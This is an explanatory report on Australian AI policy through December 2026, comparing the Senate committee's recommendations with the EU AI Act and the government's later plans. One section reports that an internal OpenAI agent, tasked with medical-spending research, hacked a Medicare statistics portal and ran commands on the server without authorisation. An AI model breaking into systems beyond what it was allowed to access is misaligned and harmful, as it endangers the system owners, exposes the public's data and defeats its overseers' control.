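The EU AI Act bans a few practices, regulates high-risk uses, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which it does not class as high-risk. The committee's summary of the Act, which it took from Universities Australia, covered banned, high-risk and other applications but left out the rules for models. The closest foreign precedent for recommendation 3 was Canada's failed bill, which would have applied guardrails to all general-purpose models.

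High-risk uses in the EU include recruitment, access to education and credit, and parts of law enforcement. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources explained that some narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt, but that a system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. The duties on high-risk systems apply whether the software relies on a large general-purpose model or a small specialised one.

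The rules for general-purpose models apply even if nobody uses the model for a high-risk purpose. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, audio, images or video and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations to train, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The Reserve Bank's flower classifier would meet neither condition. The guidelines are not binding, but they indicate how regulators are likely to interpret the law, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

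Article 53 of the Act requires the provider of such a model to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The EU requires this summary without classing the model as high-risk. The summary would not name every book, but it addresses the question about training data that Amazon, Google and Meta had avoided in Australia.

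The EU rules give smaller developers some relief. The European Commission says companies take on a provider's duties only if they modify a model significantly, so the start-up that retrained Llama might have none of those duties. Free and open-source models are also exempt from the documentation commitments in the EU's code of practice unless they pose systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

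Systemic-risk models are the most capable ones, whose failures or misuse could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider can contest that presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The code of practice, which companies can sign to help show compliance, singles out four dangers, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025):

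- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation.

The Act's duties for general-purpose and systemic-risk models have applied since 2 August 2025, with two more years for models already on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

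The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to listed uses such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. National authorities will do most of the enforcement.

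### Illustration: two models and a recruiter

The table shows how each scheme would treat two hypothetical general-purpose language models and a recruiter's use of them to rank CVs. Training model A took 3 × 10^24 operations, and training model B took 3 × 10^25. The recruiter uses one tool built on each model.

| Scheme | Model A (3 × 10^24) | Model B (3 × 10^25) | Ranking CVs with either model |
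|---|---|---|---|
| Committee's recommendations | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| Proposals paper, all models covered | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| Proposals paper, threshold of 10^25 | Below threshold | High-risk | High-risk |
| Proposals paper, threshold of 10^26 | Below threshold | Below threshold | High-risk |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose duties | General-purpose and systemic-risk duties | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 |

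The right-hand column is the same throughout because a biased ranking can keep someone from getting a job whichever model produced it. Model B's extra computing power matters more for dangers that grow with a model's abilities, such as help with cyberattacks. A compute threshold therefore does little to protect job applicants, and a law that also aims to prevent cyberattacks needs more than a rule about recruitment.

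Under the proposals paper, the developer of model A might have duties even with a threshold. The principles cover foreseeable uses, and a developer can foresee that recruiters will ask a language model to compare CVs. The department did not explain how specific a foreseeable use had to be. If comparing CVs were specific enough, a threshold would exempt very few language models.

The committee's approach differs most from the EU's in the case of model A. In Australia, its developer would have to follow the guardrails for high-risk AI, including a conformity assessment before release. In the EU, the developer would mainly have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It could skip much of the documentation if it released the model as free and open-source software.

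## What the government did with the recommendations, 2025 to December 2026

### The change of approach in 2025

Labor won the May 2025 election, but the re-elected government was less interested in an AI Act. Ed Husic, the industry minister behind the proposals paper, lost his place in the ministry, and Tim Ayres replaced him. In August the Productivity Commission advised the government to pause work on the mandatory guardrails until it had reviewed existing laws for gaps. The commission would accept AI-specific rules only where changes to general laws could not solve the problem.

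That was close to the Coalition senators' position. Such a review could take years, and the guardrails would remain on hold in the meantime.

Husic, by then a backbencher, called publicly for an economy-wide AI Act. Treasurer Jim Chalmers wanted to regulate as much as necessary and as little as possible. In November 2025 Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, described a careful approach in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* and emphasised the investment, productivity and higher living standards that AI could bring.

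The government's National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 made this approach official. Its goals were to capture the economic opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. It relied on existing laws and regulators for safety and did not adopt the ten guardrails. According to the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, a new AI Safety Institute would test emerging AI and advise regulators on whether AI companies were complying with the law.

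The institute resembled the national safety centre that David Pocock had requested in addition to the committee's 13 recommendations. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland called it "an excellent move" in Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI safety institute*, but warned that the institute would have to negotiate with AI companies for access. That was a serious limitation because companies could refuse.

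### The formal response of April 2026

The Australian Government tabled its response to the committee on 1 April 2026, sixteen months after the report and more than a year past the three-month deadline. It grouped the recommendations under seven themes instead of answering them one by one. Each part of the response lists the relevant recommendation numbers at the start, then describes government programs. In the part covering recommendation 3, the government did not say whether it agreed with the recommendation.

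The government in effect rejected the central recommendations. In its response, it called a "comprehensive regulatory approach" essential, but said that established laws, including those on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination, workplaces and online safety, would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks. It did not discuss an economy-wide AI Act, a definition of high-risk AI or the treatment of general-purpose models.

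The government instead chose to amend particular laws as problems appeared. In August 2024, for example, it had changed the Criminal Code to make clear that the offence of sharing sexual material without consent covers images made with AI. This approach works well when the harmful act is known and a person commits it, but it does less about the gap the Industry Department had identified in 2024, which is that few laws impose duties on the companies that train AI models.

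In its response, the government mentioned completed reviews of AI in health care and of software in medical devices. These were part of the work the Productivity Commission wanted done first, but the government did not say there which harms existing law did not cover in the rest of the economy.

The government gave the AI Safety Institute $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The institute would test frontier models, share what it learned with ministers and regulators, and work with similar bodies overseas. The response stated that the institute "will not be a regulator".

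Some of the other recommendations fared better:

- **Australian capability:** The response listed $362 million in research grants and a new funding round for partnerships between businesses and researchers. Much of this was existing spending.
- **Work:** The government promised to keep talking with employers and unions. Safe Work Australia, the national policy body for workplace safety, was considering AI in a review of the model safety laws.
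- **Copyright:** The government had ruled out an exception that would let companies copy works for text and data mining, which includes AI training. It was still discussing licensing and cheaper ways for creators to enforce their rights.
- **Automated decisions:** The Attorney-General's Department was drafting a common framework for government agencies. The government had accepted the Robodebt Royal Commission's call for a body to monitor such decisions, but the response reported no progress on creating one.

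The jobs section of the government's response relied on a 2025 study by Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, which found that only 4 per cent of workers were in occupations highly exposed to automation and that the largest effects on employment were at least a decade away. The government acknowledged that the study was based on the capabilities of GPT-4, a model released in March 2023. Much more capable models were in use by April 2026, so the study is weak evidence of how soon those effects might arrive.

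Hunter Jay, a software engineer who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, wrote to the government to complain that it was ignoring the physical dangers of advanced AI and moving far too slowly (*A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*). The first complaint is slightly too strong, because the government's response mentioned national security risks and a group of agencies working on AI and synthetic biology. But it proposed no duties for the companies whose models might create those dangers. The second complaint is easier to support, given how long the government took to respond.

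### The July speech and the plan for national standards

Prime Minister Albanese changed direction three and a half months later. In a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, he said he wanted to attract frontier AI investment but also set conditions on access to the Australian market, according to Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points*. He set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the policy, which the industry department had led until then.

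Charlton, Albanese and Ayres announced in *AI in Australia's interests* that the government would also introduce a set of Australian Standards for AI, which would build on the expectations for data centres it had published in March. The Prime Minister also signalled copyright reforms to help artists and media companies keep control of their work, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

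A week later several ministers announced further priorities. These included a digital duty of care, privacy reform, safety at work, consumer risks such as surveillance pricing, and rules for automated government decisions (Fraser 2026). Henry Fraser welcomed the renewed energy but noted that the AI Safety Institute had only recently gained a general manager, about eight months after ministers announced the institute.

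The Prime Minister's department published the first proposals for the standards in September, in *Getting it right* (PM&C, 2026), a consultation paper on AI training and large data centres. The paper covered data centres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions for training frontier models, including incident reporting (Neely, *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, 2026). It also covered power, water and effects on the electricity grid (International Business Times, *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards*, 2026).

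### The Medicare portal breach

An OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website when Albanese gave his July speech, but his government did not know. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running commands on a computer, as well as write text. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament on 23 November. Senator Fatima Payman, a former member of Sheldon's committee, had requested them.

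OpenAI had assigned the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, it tried and failed to access non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the universal health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

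OpenAI later said that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It had read parts of the program files and settings and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or other personal information. Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The delays in reporting the breach were more troubling than the stolen data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute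 did not hear of it until 19 September.

A legal duty to report incidents would have addressed only part of this delay. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, up to 54 passed before OpenAI documented the breach, and at least 29 passed afterwards. A reporting deadline could have shortened those last 29 or more days, but the earlier delay depended on how closely the company monitored its own agents. The government's nine-day delay was a separate problem.

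### The rapid review

The government commissioned a review in September and released its 18 recommendations on 10 November, but not its findings. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. The government accepted every recommendation, although several commit it to very little. Recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Recommendation 4 is to explore protections for developers and others who disclose incidents or near misses. The published review creates no new duty, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out.

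Recommendation 8 suggests criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation and a possible "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit the offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would presumably not have to show that anyone at the company intended the model to hack a website. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

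The breach illustrates a weakness the Industry Department described in 2024, when it warned that many statutes assume that a human acts and makes decisions. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. When journalists asked Albanese whether that was because the company had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

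### Binding duties for frontier companies

On the same day, the government went beyond the review and promised a regulator with power to impose significant penalties. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six planned duties for AI companies:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
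- notify the government of cybersecurity incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

The AI Safety Institute, which would remain separate from the regulator, would carry out the independent assessments. Companies would have a legal duty to give assessors access, which would help with the problem Noetel had raised. The institute's budget, which averages about $7.5 million a year, was set before it had this job. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people who could do the testing.

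Others disagreed about whether the plan was strong enough. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wanted criminal liability for the people who run AI companies because he thought it almost impossible to set fines large enough to matter to such wealthy firms. OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, thought the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the supply chain for frontier AI. She called existing copyright licensing arrangements the main barrier to training models in Australia. Her argument is awkward for the government, which has promised both to attract AI investment and to strengthen copyright protection.

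By early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. Neely expected legislation in early 2027 and Information Age expected it in 2027, but EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government had set no date.

### How close the plan comes to recommendations 1 and 3

The November plan follows much of the committee's reasoning. It would bind developers directly, before anyone suffers harm, and give a regulator power to enforce the rules. These were the main advantages of Option 3. The plan is also based on the principle behind recommendation 3, that a model can need regulation whatever its customers use it for.

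The plan is stricter than the 2024 guardrails in two respects. The new law would require independent evaluation, whereas the Industry Department had left open whether developers could assess their own compliance. The new duties would also cover both development and deployment, while the guardrails concentrated on systems about to go on the market or into use. Because of that focus, and because none of the guardrails clearly required a developer to report an incident to the government promptly, they might have done little about the June breach, which involved an internal agent. Albanese did not say directly whether the incident would have breached the new duties.

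But the plan covers many fewer companies than Recommendation 3, which was not limited to frontier AI companies. The government defines these as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes. The plan is closer to the EU's extra duties for systemic-risk models, and it avoids the burden on start-ups that the committee had overlooked. However, it has no published threshold. If the definition depends on which models are currently the most advanced, a developer's duties for a model could end once better ones appear, even though the older model is no less dangerous. The bill would need a fixed test of capability or computing power to prevent that.

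The plan also leaves out high-risk uses, the main subject of recommendation 1. The bill is expected to include copyright protections and energy rules for data centres, but none of the six duties would apply to a recruiter that uses software to rank CVs. The plan would not require anyone to test the software for bias or to give a rejected applicant a way to challenge the result.

A separate change does affect that recruiter. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions software makes or substantially helps to make. Neely notes, citing the privacy regulator's guidance, that this duty applies even if a person checks the output. An applicant could therefore learn from the policy that the recruiter uses such software, but would not receive an explanation of their own result. The committee had wanted people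 to have a right to request that information, and the government was still considering this in April. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* consultation on a further privacy bill closed on 18 September.

Neely describes the outcome as a series of AI obligations, each with its own timetable, and warns that this piecemeal regime "never feels urgent" to the organisations it covers. The committee had also worried about gradual reform when it rejected Option 2. So far the government has prioritised frontier safety, and people affected by ordinary high-risk uses are still waiting for protection.

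### Where the 13 recommendations stand

The table gives the position in early December 2026. For recommendations 4 to 8 and 12 it relies mainly on the April response.

| Recommendation | Position |
|---|---|
| 1. One Act for high-risk uses | Not adopted; narrower standards bill planned for 2027 |
| 2. Principles and a list to define high risk | Not adopted |
| 3. General-purpose models listed as high-risk | Not adopted; duties planned for frontier companies only |
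| 4. Support for Australian AI capability | Partly carried out through grants and other programs |
| 5. High-risk definition to cover rights at work | Not adopted; reviews of workplace law continuing |
| 6. Work health and safety law extended to AI | Under review |
| 7. Consultation with workers and employers | Under way |
| 8. Consultation with creative workers | Under way |
| 9. Disclosure of, and payment for, training material | No new duty; data mining exception ruled out and licensing under discussion |
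| 10. Payment for AI output based on creators' work | No payment scheme; broader copyright protections promised |
| 11. Privacy Act reforms on automated decisions | Partly carried out; disclosure in privacy policies starts on 10 December |
| 12. Framework and monitoring body for government decisions | Accepted; framework still in development |
| 13. Coordinated growth of AI infrastructure | Expectations published in March; binding standards planned |
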